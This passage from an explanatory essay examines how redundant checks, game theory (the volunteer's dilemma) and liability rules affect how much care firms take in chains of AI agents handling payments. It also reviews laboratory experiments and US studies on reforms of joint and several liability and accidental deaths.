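If one checker misses 30 per cent of faults, two equally careful and independent checkers both miss 30 per cent of 30 per cent, or 9 per cent. This is the main argument for a second check, and the pair can still do better than one checker even if having a partner makes each less careful. The pair does worse only if each checker's miss rate rises from 30 per cent to more than about 55 per cent, because 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.30.

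Two checkers can each be less careful than one working alone and still catch as many faults between them. How much less careful depends on how good the lone checker is. If a lone checker misses a fraction *m* of faults, the pair misses the same fraction when each partner independently misses √*m*.

| A lone checker misses | Two equally careful checkers together miss | The pair breaks even when each misses | Fall in each partner's catch rate at that point |
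|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 32% | 24% |
| 30% | 9% | 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 36% | 77% | 44% |

In the 2018 experiments, people with partners each found a quarter fewer failures than people working alone. A drop of that size cancels the benefit of a second checker if a lone checker would miss about 11 per cent of faults. If a lone checker would miss more than that, the pair still catches more. This helps explain why pairs did so well with the mammogram-like images, where a lone inspector missed 60 per cent. It also means that the better a payments firm's screening already is, the less it can relax before it cancels the benefit of another firm's check.

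Here too, a shared look-up tool reduces the benefit. If false entries in it cause ten of every hundred frauds, neither firm can catch those ten, however hard it tries. Each firm still misses 30 in total, but together they miss about 14 instead of 9.

### When adding guards makes a plant less safe

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American experts urged Congress to post more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could backfire for three reasons. First, guards are not independent of one another, and a single fault can defeat all of them. For instance, each new recruit might be working with the attackers. Second, guards may shirk because they count on their colleagues. Third, managers who feel safer with more guards may take more risks in running the plant.

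Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, gives the numbers behind the argument about shirking. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60 per cent effective each and 84 per cent effective together. Three guards do about as well as two, four are barely better than one, and five are worse than one. With six, the effectiveness of each guard and of the whole force falls to zero.

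Bunn objects that this collapse depends on assuming that each new guard subtracts a fixed amount from the others' effectiveness. If each new guard instead multiplies it by 0.85, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, six guards are more than 99 per cent effective. No public data showed which assumption was right, but Bunn thinks the multiplying version is more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not believe that six guards are useless.

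More guards can also make each one more effective. Bunn reports that guards at some American plants expected to be outgunned in an attack and said they would probably run away. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. With a larger force, a plant can also require two people to be present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. In both cases, one guard's care complements another's, an effect that an argument about shirking leaves out.

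Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three arguments. Shared faults could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking wasted effort and made shared faults worse. Bolder operation did not make extra guards counterproductive. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't measure how much real guards shirk. They do suggest that in a chain of agents, five checks using the same source are more worrying than five slightly careless checks using different sources.

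### Arrangements that keep effort up

Individual feedback has the most direct support, because the 2018 experiments compared partners who expected it with partners who did not. For an agent chain, this would mean recording what each firm's check caught and missed, not only whether the whole chain let a fraud through. Such a record could exist under any liability rule.

Blind second checks also kept effort up in the laboratory. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, explains that on a ward this requires the second nurse to compare the prepared medicine with the original order before looking at the first nurse's verification. In the travel case, the payments firm would get the hotel's account details from a different source than the travel firm used, before learning whether the travel firm had approved the payment. This protects against faults the two checks might share,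 as well as against reduced effort.

Another option is to give each checker a separate task. Cymek cites research showing that people loaf more when their contribution merely duplicates someone else's. If only the travel firm confirmed the price and only the payments firm confirmed the account holder's name, neither could leave its check to the other. But no one would recheck the name, so the 30 per cent of wrong names that the payments firm missed would all get through. Separate tasks work best for faults that one careful checker can catch almost every time.

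Faults stay rare under all of these arrangements, and people are bad at finding things they seldom see. Breast screening turns up three to five cancers per thousand cases, and in the travel case only one booking in a thousand went wrong. Airports deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. Firms in an agent chain could send one another harmless test payments with false account numbers, which would keep reviewers in practice and show how many each firm catches. Bunn recommended collecting data from mock attacks on nuclear plants for much the same reason, although the guards there always know when a test is under way, while test payments can be sent without warning.

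## Games in which every player bears the whole loss

The people who became less careful in the 2016 control-room experiment lost no money as a result. Under a full-loss rule, each firm in a chain of AI agents would pay for the whole of any harm, so it would have far more reason to check. Game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others do, can help predict whether firms would still rely on one another to check. In the simplest case they would, though much less than if they split the loss.

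### A check that one firm can make for everyone

Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) describes a game in which everyone in a group benefits if one member makes a sacrifice, and everyone loses if nobody does. Diekmann saw it as a model of the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had described.

The travel case fits this game with one change. Suppose the expected loss is still 100 dollars a booking, but any firm can pay 10 dollars for a check that always catches the fraud. Each firm decides without seeing what the others do, and under the full-loss rule each pays 100 dollars if nobody checks.

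Neither running the check nor skipping it is always best. A firm that skips the check saves 10 dollars if another firm runs it, and loses 90 dollars if no other firm does. So the firm has to guess how likely the others are to skip.

Let *L* be the loss, *c* the cost of a check, *n* the number of firms and *q* the probability that each firm skips. Checking costs *c* for certain. Skipping costs *L* only if the other *n* − 1 firms all skip too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1). The firms can't all check for certain, because each would then do better to skip, and they can't all skip for certain, because each would then do better to check. If they all behave alike, checking and skipping must therefore cost the same on average:

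*c* = *L* × *q*^(*n*−1), so *q* = (*c*/*L*)^(1/(*n*−1))

The probability that nobody checks is *q*^*n* = (*c*/*L*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). It is a Nash equilibrium for every firm to skip the check with probability *q*, meaning that no firm can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If the firms split the loss equally, *L*/*n* replaces *L*. The table assumes that a check costs $10 and the loss is $100.

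| Firms | Full loss: each skips | Full loss: nobody checks | Equal split: each skips | Equal split: nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 32% | 3.2% | 55% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% | 84% | 42% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% | 100% | 100% |

Under the full-loss rule, each firm's possible loss does not shrink as more firms join. When ten firms split the loss instead, each stands to lose only 10 dollars, the cost of the check, so none gains by checking. With the full-loss rule, the chance that nobody checks never rises above 10 per cent, however many firms there are.

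Players who each bear the whole loss still rely on one another to act, and this does more damage when checks are expensive. If Dillbary's four bystanders split a 100-dollar loss equally, none would spend 60 dollars to save a 25-dollar share. If each faced the full 100 dollars, a bystander would spend the 60 dollars only if they thought the others probably wouldn't act. In the equilibrium where all four behave alike, each holds back 84 per cent of the time, and nobody acts about half the time.

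The firms also waste money on duplicate checks. With five firms and a 10-dollar check, an average of 2.2 firms check each booking. These checks and the frauds that get through cost about 27 dollars a booking, while one reliable check would cost 10. Each firm's expected cost is 10 dollars, the same as if it always checked, so on average it gains nothing from the other firms' checks.

### Leaving the check to one firm

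The same game has equilibria in which one firm always checks and the others never do. The firm that checks would lose 90 dollars by stopping, and each of the others would waste 10 dollars by starting. With five firms, four take no care, yet no fraud gets through and the total cost is as low as possible.

There is one such equilibrium for each firm, and every firm prefers those in which another firm does the checking. Firms whose agents found each other a second ago have had no chance to agree on one. A contract, an industry custom or a statute could name the payments firm as the one that checks. This would need little enforcement, because once the payments firm knows that the others are relying on it, checking is in its own interest. The same approach works when the firms split the loss, if there are fewer than ten of them. Naming one firm can therefore matter more than increasing what every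 firm owes.

The order in which firms act can also determine who checks. Suppose the payments firm acts last and can see whether anyone has checked. If nobody has, it will check, since it would otherwise lose 100 dollars. The travel firm can foresee this and skip its own check. The last firm with enough at stake therefore does the checking, and the fraud never gets through.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian models two parties who choose how much effort to put into keeping a system running, and finds a similar advantage for whoever moves first. The first mover can do nothing and leave the work to the second. If the second cares less about failures, or finds effort more burdensome, the system ends up less reliable than if both had chosen at the same time. Varian advises letting the party with less to gain from its effort move first. An agent chain would fit this advice if it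 ended with a well-funded payments firm, but not if it ended with a tiny tool provider.

### What players do in the laboratory

The equation predicts that adding players makes each one less likely to volunteer and makes it more likely that nobody does. Most of the evidence comes from people, and it supports only the first prediction. Researchers now also have language models play the game, as in *Coopshift* (2026).

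In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested groups of different sizes. According to *Application*, a textbook chapter that reanalyses their data, every player received 1 if anyone volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2. When nobody volunteered, each player lost the full 0.8 rather than a share of a fixed loss, which makes the game a close match for the full-loss rule.

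In theory, the chance that nobody volunteers should have risen from 6 per cent in pairs to 22 per cent in groups of twelve. Goeree and colleagues found that people did volunteer less in larger groups, but that groups without a volunteer became rarer. In the reanalysis, a model fitted to the data estimates that people volunteer 67 per cent of the time in pairs and 20 per cent of the time in groups of twelve, which would leave about 11 per cent of pairs and 7 per cent of the larger groups without a volunteer.

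Goeree and colleagues explain the difference by adding "noise" to the theory, so that people sometimes choose the less profitable option, especially when it earns them only slightly less. Without noise, each member of a group of twelve would volunteer only about 12 per cent of the time. Most mistakes are therefore in favour of volunteering, and one volunteer is enough to save the whole group.

This is only moderately reassuring about firms. A payments firm that knows what its checks cost and how often the travel firm runs its own may make fewer generous mistakes than a student. Its behaviour would then be closer to what the equation predicts, and adding firms could make it more likely that nobody checks.

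Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, studied people who had no money of their own at stake. Eighty participants in Copenhagen were either bystanders or victims. A victim started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander paid 4 points to stop the loss. In the main rounds, each bystander chose in advance how many seconds to wait before helping if nobody else had.

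| Bystanders in the group | A bystander helps at once | A bystander never helps | The victim gets help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 28.6% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 35.3% | 98.2% |

Most bystanders in groups waited rather than refusing to help, apparently hoping that someone else would pay. Campos-Mercade takes this as evidence of strategic reasoning, because people who only felt less responsible would have had no reason to wait. The experiment also rules out confusion about whether the victim needed help, since the bystanders knew exactly what the victim stood to lose.

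Victims nevertheless did better in larger groups, which Campos-Mercade attributes to differences between people. About 30 per cent of the bystanders never helped. The chance that a randomly drawn group contains only such people is 30 per cent with one bystander, 9 per cent with two and less than 1 per cent with four. These figures are close to the shares of victims who got no help. In a second set of rounds, with a running clock, the share of victims who got help again rose with group size, from 78.6 to 92.2 per cent.

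Victims got immediate help 61 per cent of the time when there was one bystander, but only 34 per cent of the time when there were two or four. The larger groups caught up by the third second. In the travel case, the money could already have gone by then, so the delay matters more for payments than these results suggest.

*Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar pattern in games where people could give money away. Each person gave less often when others could also give, but the recipient ended up with more. In *Yes, I'll do it*, however, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the volunteer's dilemma once, in groups of 3 to about 100, and found that volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups.

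*Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, by Battaglini and Palfrey, analyses players who differ in ways that only they know, such as their cost of volunteering. In the model, the average player always gains from a larger group, even when the larger group is less likely to succeed, because each player bears the cost less often. This would be a benefit for firms, but not for a customer whose money went to a fraudster.

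### Checks that miss some faults

The equation is for a check that catches every fraud. Real checks miss some, so a second or third can be worth running. Suppose each firm's check catches 70 per cent of frauds, independently of the others, and still costs 10 dollars.

The first check prevents 70 dollars of expected loss and leaves 30. The second catches 70 per cent of the remainder, which prevents another 21 dollars of loss and leaves 9. Under the full-loss rule, the firm that runs the second check saves the whole 21 dollars itself, so two of the three firms check. The third firm would spend 10 dollars to save 6.30 of the remaining 9, so it doesn't check.

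If the three firms split the loss, those savings fall to $23.30, $7 and $2.10 for the firm that runs the check. Only the first is more than the $10 a check costs, so only one firm checks, and the expected loss is $30 instead of $9.

| Checks run | Cost of checks | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| 3 | 30 | 2.70 | 32.70 |

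Two checks give the lowest total, so the third firm is right to do nothing, even when the interests of the customer and the other firms are counted. Liability has produced the right amount of care, but an inspector who visited only the third firm might conclude that it had failed, because that firm faces the full loss and takes no precautions.

The three firms might not agree on which of them should skip its check. If they all behave alike under the full-loss rule, each checks 89 per cent of the time. The expected loss is then about 5.40 dollars, compared with 9 dollars when two firms always check, though the extra checks cost more than they save. Failing to coordinate can therefore reduce harm when checks are imperfect.

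Firms can also choose how carefully to check. Suppose each minute of review costs a dollar and removes a tenth of the remaining expected loss. A firm that faces the full loss keeps reviewing until the expected loss falls to 10 dollars, because after that another minute saves less than a dollar. The total amount of review is the same whether one firm does it all or five divide it, and that amount is efficient. If three firms split the loss equally, each stops when 30 dollars remain. In this example, the full-loss rule fully corrects the amount of care but doesn't determine who provides it.

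This result depends on every minute being equally productive. Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, models people who look for a fact and share it with their contacts if they find it. With more contacts, each person searches less. Everyone becomes better informed about facts that usually turn up quickly, but worse informed about facts that take a long search. By analogy, adding firms to a chain should make it more likely to catch mismatched names, which a reviewer sees at once, but could make it less likely to catch a well-disguised supplier fraud that takes hours to uncover.

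Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, likewise shows in a model that assigning more people to the same task can make a system less reliable, because each leaves the work to the others. Sagan assumed this loss of effort in his discussion of nuclear guards, whereas in these models it follows from each party's own calculation.

### When every firm has to do its part

Some precautions work only if everyone takes them. Suppose four firms each hold a copy of the password to a customer's bank account. Securing a copy costs 10 dollars. If any copies are left unsecured, the expected loss is 100 dollars, regardless of how many.

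Varian would call this a weakest-link problem, which he compares to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. He contrasts it with two other cases. In a "best shot" problem there are several walls and only the highest matters, as when one perfect check stops a fraud. In a "total effort" problem the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, as with the minutes of review.

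No firm can leave a weakest-link task to the others. The fourth firm can prevent the whole loss by securing its copy if the other three have secured theirs, but it would waste its 10 dollars if any of them had not. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which every firm secures its copy and one in which none does. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, give the example of aircraft maintenance, where one negligent mechanic can cause a crash and so weakens the others' reason to be careful.

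A full-loss rule is unnecessary here and can do harm. If the four firms split the loss, a firm that expects the others to protect the password spends 10 dollars to save 25. In general, a firm's equal share of the loss exceeds the cost of its precaution if and only if the whole loss exceeds the total cost of all the firms' precautions. Splitting the loss therefore gives firms a reason to protect the password exactly when doing so is worthwhile. Under a full-loss rule, twelve firms would together spend 120 dollars to prevent a 100-dollar loss.

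Varian reaches the same conclusion for identical parties in a weakest-link system. However many there are, the effort they choose on their own is efficient, provided they settle on the best equilibrium. If their costs differ, adding parties makes the system less reliable, because the party with the highest cost sets the level of effort for all. In a total-effort system, adding parties with different costs makes it more reliable, because the party with the lowest cost supplies the effort. So whether a longer agent chain is riskier depends partly on whether its firms share one review or each guard a copy of the same password.

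The best liability rule also differs. For total effort, Varian would make the party that can prevent failures at the lowest cost pay for the others' losses. For the weakest link, strict liability is generally inadequate because the parties in Varian's model are also the victims, and a party that will be fully compensated for any failure has no reason to do its part. A negligence rule avoids this problem. With a known standard of care, each party also knows what to expect of the others, which helps them reach the good equilibrium. In the travel case, a customer who is sure of a full refund may likewise stop asking to approve large payments.

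The law of causation can undermine even a clear standard. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. If two firms both leak the password, each can answer that the thief would have got in through the other's leak. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* discusses this as "concurrent causation", where either careless act alone would have caused the full harm. A court that applied the test literally would find neither firm liable, so a firm that expected a leak elsewhere would have no reason to prevent its own. Skipped checks don't raise this problem, because the loss would not have happened if any one of the firms had done its check.

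### Facing the whole loss without always paying it

The password example shows that splitting a loss is sometimes good enough, but "Moral Hazard in Teams", a 1982 paper by the economist Bengt Holmström, showed why it usually isn't. It considers partners who divide what they produce, and who can each produce a little more by working a little harder. Each partner bears the full burden of that extra effort but receives only a share of the result, and so works less than would be best for the group. To give everyone the right incentive, the partnership would have to pay every partner the whole of each additional dollar, but it has only one dollar to divide among them.

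By the same arithmetic, if four firms must each pay for the whole loss, together they pay four times the harm. The surplus has to go outside the group, for example to the state.

Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, had already analysed a rule that avoids this difficulty. They argued that joint and several liability leads to efficient care when parties are liable only if negligent and the standard of care is clear. In their example, either the subcontractor or the main contractor could prevent a defective building foundation, the first by doing the work properly and the second by supervising it closely.

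The rule works because it does not fix the firms' shares in advance. In Kornhauser and Revesz's landfill model, if only one firm is careless, it pays for all the extra damage, yet the firms together never pay more than the harm.

Kornhauser and Revesz show why two firms would not both stay careless in the hope of splitting the damages. Together they would owe damages for all the extra harm their carelessness causes. If the court has set the standard correctly, those damages exceed what they save in total. However they split the damages, at least one firm would pay more than it saves, so that firm would do better to meet the standard.

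For the 10-dollar check, the right standard would require one named firm to run it. That firm would face a 100-dollar loss if it didn't, and the others could rely on it without being negligent. Requiring all five firms to check would cost 50 dollars a booking, when one firm could do the job for 10. So negligence law does the most good here by selecting one of the equilibria in which a single firm checks, which requires a court to know which firm is best placed to do so.

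The argument also fails when the court cannot accurately observe how much care each firm took, as Carvell and colleagues note. In an agent chain without logs, a court may hold a careful firm liable or let a careless one go, and neither firm then bears the whole loss from its own lapse.

Under strict liability, the firms' shares must again add up to the harm. Kornhauser and Revesz find that joint liability fails here. Suppose the damage from a landfill, in dollars, is the square of the number of tonnes in it, and two firms each dumped 5 tonnes. The damage is 100 dollars and each firm pays 50. If one firm dumps another tonne, the damage rises to 121 dollars. That firm now has 6 of the 11 tonnes and pays 66 dollars, while the other pays 55. The extra tonne did 21 dollars of damage but cost the firm that dumped it only 16.

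One remedy, which Kornhauser and Revesz credit to Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson, is to charge each firm for how much its waste increases the total damage. Without the first firm's 5 tonnes, the damage would be 25 dollars instead of 100, so that firm owes 75. The second firm owes the same. Together they pay 150 dollars for 100 dollars of damage, as expected from Holmström's argument.

This remedy requires someone to know how much each firm dumped. In 1988 Segerson proposed a charge for cases where nobody knows this, such as fertiliser that washes into a river from many farms. The authority measures only the total pollution in the river and makes every polluter's payment depend on it, so that each one pays for the full damage from whatever it adds.

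Cooter and Porat build on the same idea. They start from the problem that a court can often verify the total harm but not who caused which part of it, which is also true of an agent chain with missing logs. They would charge every participant for the "excessive" harm, which is the actual total minus the total that would remain if everyone took efficient care. If the rule works, the threat of this charge is enough to make each firm take efficient care, so harm never exceeds the efficient level and nobody pays anything.

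A hypothetical chain of three firms handles a million bookings a year. Fraudsters attack one booking in a thousand and take 100,000 dollars each time they succeed. If two of the firms run checks, and each check catches 70 per cent of the attacks that reach it, about 9 million dollars of losses remain. The authority sets that as the target. If either firm stopped checking, it would save 10 million dollars, but losses would rise to 30 million and each of the three firms would owe the full 21 million dollar excess. Both therefore keep checking. In an average year losses match the target, so no firm owes anything and the third has no reason to start checking.

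Economists have tested charges of this kind in laboratory games in which people play polluting firms. In John Spraggon's "Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards" (2002), charges that rose with the group's total pollution brought that total close to the target, although individuals often made quite different choices from those the theory predicted. François Cochard, Marc Willinger and Anastasios Xepapadeas (2005) found that a charge for pollution above the target worked well, but a version that also paid everyone a bonus when pollution fell below the target did worse than no regulation. These games suggest that group charges can control the total, which is what a customer cares about, without making each player behave efficiently.

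### Collusion and unfair burdens

The theory assumes that each firm decides alone. Firms that can make side deals would respond differently to a full-loss rule, because together they owe several times the harm. In the chain with three imperfect checks, the third check costs 10 dollars and prevents only 6.30 dollars of harm, but it would save the three firms 18.90 dollars in total payments, so they would pay for it if they cooperated. The excess-harm rule largely removes this incentive to overspend, since no firm saves anything by pushing losses below the target. A bonus for beating the target would restore that incentive.

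In a worse kind of deal, the firms would pay the victim not to report the fraud. Suppose a 100,000-dollar fraud would cost each of three firms 100,000 dollars, with 100,000 of the total going to the customer and 200,000 to the state. The firms could instead offer the customer 150,000 dollars to stay silent. The customer would gain 50,000 dollars, the firms would save 150,000 between them, and the authority would never learn that the chain had failed. Ordinary joint and several liability doesn't create this opportunity, because the firms never owe more in total than the customer could collect.

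The three firms could also merge, which would reduce what they owe from 300,000 dollars to 100,000. This might make the chain safer, because a single owner would have a strong reason to coordinate the checks. But a rule that multiplies the total owed by the number of companies also rewards a company for buying its suppliers when it has no other reason to.

Fairness is a problem even without collusion. If one firm in the million-booking chain stops checking, the firm that kept checking and the tool provider that was never supposed to check each owe 21 million dollars too. A small tool provider might leave the market rather than risk such a bill, and if it stayed, the threat would deter it less because it couldn't pay.

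Joint and several liability can impose a milder version of the same burden. Kornhauser and Revesz consider two equally careless firms that face a claim for 100 dollars, each with a separate 50 per cent chance of losing in court. Each firm expects to pay 25 dollars under proportionate liability but 37.50 under joint and several liability, because a firm that loses while the other wins must pay the whole claim. The customer's expected recovery rises from 50 to 75 dollars, so the rule that is unfair to the firms also offsets some of the customer's difficulty in proving the case.

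The promise that careful firms will pay nothing also depends on losses being predictable. With a million bookings a year, there are enough attempted frauds for the total loss to stay fairly close to 9 million dollars. A small chain with 1,000 bookings a year would face about one attempt a year, and its target would be 9,000 dollars. Two careful checks would still miss a fraud about once in eleven years. That year's loss would exceed the target by 91,000 dollars, and each of the three firms would owe that amount despite having taken all the care the rule required.

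## US states that cut back joint and several liability

Joint and several liability is the traditional rule in American common law. Critics call it the "deep pockets" rule and say it encourages expensive lawsuits against rich defendants who had little to do with the accident. States began to restrict it in the mid-1970s, and many more did so in the mid-1980s, as liability insurance became more expensive. Carvell and colleagues list 34 states that changed the rule between 1981 and 2004. These changes are the closest thing to a real-world test of whether people take less care when each is liable for the whole loss.

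Most of the reforms set a threshold, commonly 50 per cent of the fault, and a defendant below it owes only its own share. With a 50 per cent threshold, none of the four firms in the travel case would have to pay for the others. Some states were stricter with defendants. Texas, for example, began with a threshold of 10 per cent in 1988 and raised it to 50 per cent in 1995.

Because states changed their laws at different times and some never did, researchers can compare them. If accidental deaths fall by 5 per cent in a state that reforms its law and by 2 per cent over the same years in states that don't, the estimated effect of the reform is a fall of 3 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it works only if deaths in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the reform.

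### Accidental deaths before and after reform

Carvell and colleagues used data from every death certificate filed in the United States from 1981 to 2004. They analysed road deaths separately because states were also changing their laws on drunk driving and car insurance, and drug overdoses separately because they seldom lead to lawsuits. All other accidents killed about 17 people per 100,000 each year. Falls were the most common cause, followed by suffocation, drowning and fire.

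The comparison adjusted for nationwide changes from year to year and for each state's income, unemployment, age structure, alcohol consumption and hospital beds, among other things. It also allowed for a separate steady trend in each state's deaths. Otherwise, a reform would have looked effective in a state where deaths were already falling unusually fast.

After reform, deaths from these other accidents fell by 2.8 per cent, plus or minus about two percentage points. The estimate rose to 3.4 per cent when Carvell and colleagues controlled for other changes to accident law, which states often passed at the same time. Going by the lower estimate, about 1,400 fewer people would die each year if every state reformed its rule.

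| Deaths | Estimated change after reform | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents except on roads and overdoses | −3% | Yes |
| – aged 0 to 5 | −6% | Yes |
| – aged 6 to 17 | −4% | No |
| – aged 18 to 64 | −1% | No |
| – aged 65 and over | −4% | Yes |
| Road deaths | +2% | No |
| Drug overdoses | About 0% | No |

Most of the lives saved were older people's, and older people often die in falls. Carvell and colleagues suggest that people such as landlords took more care to prevent falls. Working-age adults have many of their accidents at work, where safety regulation and workers' compensation may matter more to employers than lawsuits do.

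Road deaths and overdoses served as a check, because if they had fallen too, something other than the reform was probably making states safer. Neither changed significantly, but the overdose estimate had a margin of error of more than 15 percentage points either way, so a large change can't be ruled out. Road deaths rose by an estimated 2 per cent or so, which could easily be chance. If the rise was real, it would cancel out more than half of the lives saved in the main group of accidents, because roads kill about as many people as all the accidents in that group combined.

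Two further checks are more convincing. Better hospital treatment can't explain the whole fall, because deaths outside hospitals fell by a similar amount. Deaths also didn't start to fall in the two years before a reform, as they might have if states had changed their laws while already becoming safer. Older reforms seemed to have a larger effect. Deaths were 2.1 per cent lower in the first two years of a reform and 4.6 per cent lower after more than five years, although the margins of error overlap. People may need time to learn about a new law.

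Even so, a 3 per cent fall in deaths is large for a reform that matters only when an accident has more than one possible defendant. In a 1992 survey of courts in large counties, 55 per cent of lawsuits over comparable accidents named several defendants, but many fatal accidents never lead to a lawsuit. If the reform could have affected only a fifth of these deaths, it would have had to prevent about one in seven of that fifth to produce a 3 per cent fall overall.

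### Fully liable but unlikely to pay

Carvell and colleagues think joint and several liability makes some parties careless because they don't expect to pay. Suppose a surgeon and a nurse both make careless mistakes during an operation. The hospital is liable for its nurse and has far more money than the surgeon, so the patient collects everything from the hospital. The hospital expects this, so it takes more care than its own part in the danger justifies. The surgeon expects to pay nothing and has too little financial reason to be careful.

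The hospital could try to recover the surgeon's share through contribution. But this may require a separate lawsuit, and the hospital may not bother if the surgeon has little money. Carvell and colleagues assume in their model that the richest party pays the whole award.

Cutting back joint and several liability gives the rich party a new reason to bring the others into court. In the travel case, suppose the customer sues the payments firm and the tool provider has no money. Under joint and several liability, the payments firm gains nothing by proving the tool provider was careless, because it can't recover any money from it. Under proportionate liability, the same proof reduces what the payments firm owes by 25,000 dollars, even though the tool provider will never pay that sum. The payments firm therefore has a reason to demand the tool provider's records and call its staff as witnesses.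 Responding takes the tool provider time and effort, so it is more careful in order to stay out of court.

This kind of neglect depends on who will pay, which makes it different from the bystander effect. The surgeon can be careless without expecting anyone else to prevent the harm, or feeling less responsible because the hospital is involved. A second party removes the first one's reason to be careful if it is rich, but not if it is as poor as the first. The rich party itself becomes more careful, so even in this theory joint and several liability doesn't make everyone less careful.

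Whether reform helps depends on how the harms combine. Carvell and colleagues use an example from a 1948 California case, in which two hunters fired toward a third and one of them hit him in the eye. If both had carelessly hit him, each would ideally pay for the extra harm that his own shot caused, given that the other had also fired. The table shows three possibilities, in thousands of dollars, and assumes that reform splits the damages equally.

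| Relation between the two hunters' care | Harm from one shot | Harm from both | Each should pay | Each pays after reform | Under joint and several liability, rich and poor hunter pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes: two wounds cause serious complications | 20 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 100 and 0 |
| Separable: the second wound does as much harm as the first | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 and 0 |
| Complements: most of the cost is a single trip to hospital | 90 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 100 and 0 |

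In the first row, one hunter's care makes the other's less useful. If only one fires, his shot causes 20 of harm, but if the other has fired too, it adds 80. After reform each pays 50, which is too little, so both are too careless. In the second row, the amount is exactly right. In the third, 50 is too much, so both are too careful. In every row, joint and several liability makes the rich hunter too careful and the poor one too careless. These problems wouldn't matter if courts could see exactly how careful each hunter had been, because Landes and Posner's argument for joint liability would then hold.

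The payment checks in the travel case are an extreme version of the first row. Any one check would have prevented the loss, so if all the firms are careless, each should pay the full 100,000 dollars, as under the full-loss rule. Joint and several liability also works fairly well here, because the payments firm expects to pay for the whole loss and its own check would be enough to prevent it. Carvell and colleagues acknowledge that if rich organisations are also the most efficient at preventing harm, reform should lead to more accidents.

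The theory therefore doesn't predict whether reform will increase or reduce accidents overall. The fall in deaths suggests that extra care by poorer parties outweighed any loss of care by richer ones. But this explanation is an inference, because death certificates don't record who could have prevented an accident or how much money they had.

### A study that found no benefit

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, used the same method on deaths from 1981 to 2000 and found no benefit from reforming joint and several liability. In their main model, accidental deaths rose by about 2 per cent after reform, but the increase was not statistically significant. They too excluded road deaths, but counted overdoses.

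Carvell and colleagues give two main reasons for the different results. First, overdoses rose quickly during the period, and a change in liability law could hardly have prevented them because they seldom lead to lawsuits. Second, Rubin and Shepherd's main model had no separate trend for each state. Carvell and colleagues report that without such trends, some legal changes appear to affect deaths two years before the changes happen, a sign that the estimates reflect something other than the law.

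When Rubin and Shepherd added state trends in an alternative model, the estimated effect of joint and several liability reform changed from a 2 per cent rise in deaths to a 1.4 per cent fall, but neither estimate was significant. Another version, meant to correct for why states adopt reforms, implied that deaths fell by about a third, which is hard to believe.

Rubin and Shepherd's other findings are also fragile. They credited four other reforms, including limits on manufacturers' liability and caps on damages for pain and suffering, with reducing deaths. Adding state trends eliminated the estimated benefit of limiting manufacturers' liability and left weak or no evidence for the other three. Carvell and colleagues found no effect from caps on damages for pain and suffering. An early version of Rubin and Shepherd's paper, which appeared in 2005, attributed about 14,000 fewer deaths to tort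 reform. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposed the reforms, called it "junk science". The published version put the figure at about 24,000.

Both teams did find more deaths after states changed the "collateral source rule", which stops courts from considering what the victim's own insurance has already paid. Reform can reduce damages by that amount, so a careless party may owe much less or nothing. In both teams' main models, one form of this change increased deaths by about 4.5 per cent. These results support the general idea that people take less care when they expect to pay less.

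Rubin and Shepherd also suggest that limiting liability could save lives without making any defendant more careful. Safety equipment and medicines might become cheaper, more doctors might move to the state, or potential victims might take more care because they could no longer count on full compensation. The last explanation could apply to reforms of joint and several liability, which leave victims to bear the shares of defendants who can't pay. But caps on damages also reduce compensation, and Carvell and colleagues found that caps had no clear effect on deaths.

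### Problems with comparing states

*What Drives Tort Reform Legislation?* analyzed states' decisions to adopt reforms and found that the best predictor was how much litigation a state had, as measured by insurance losses, lawyers and lawsuits. Republican control of the state government was also associated with quicker reform. A surge in lawsuits might itself have led landlords to repair their stairs, in which case deaths could have fallen without any change in the law. Deaths did not fall in the two years before reform, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

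Researchers found a more technical problem after most of these studies were finished. When states reform at different times, the usual method sometimes compares a state that has just reformed with one that reformed years earlier. Suppose that reform reduces deaths by 2 per cent at first and by 5 per cent in the long run, and that one state reforms in 1986 and another in 1992. In the years after 1992, deaths fall by 2 per cent in the second state and by another 3 per cent in the first, as its older reform takes full effect. The comparison then makes the second state's reform appear to increase deaths by 1 per cent.

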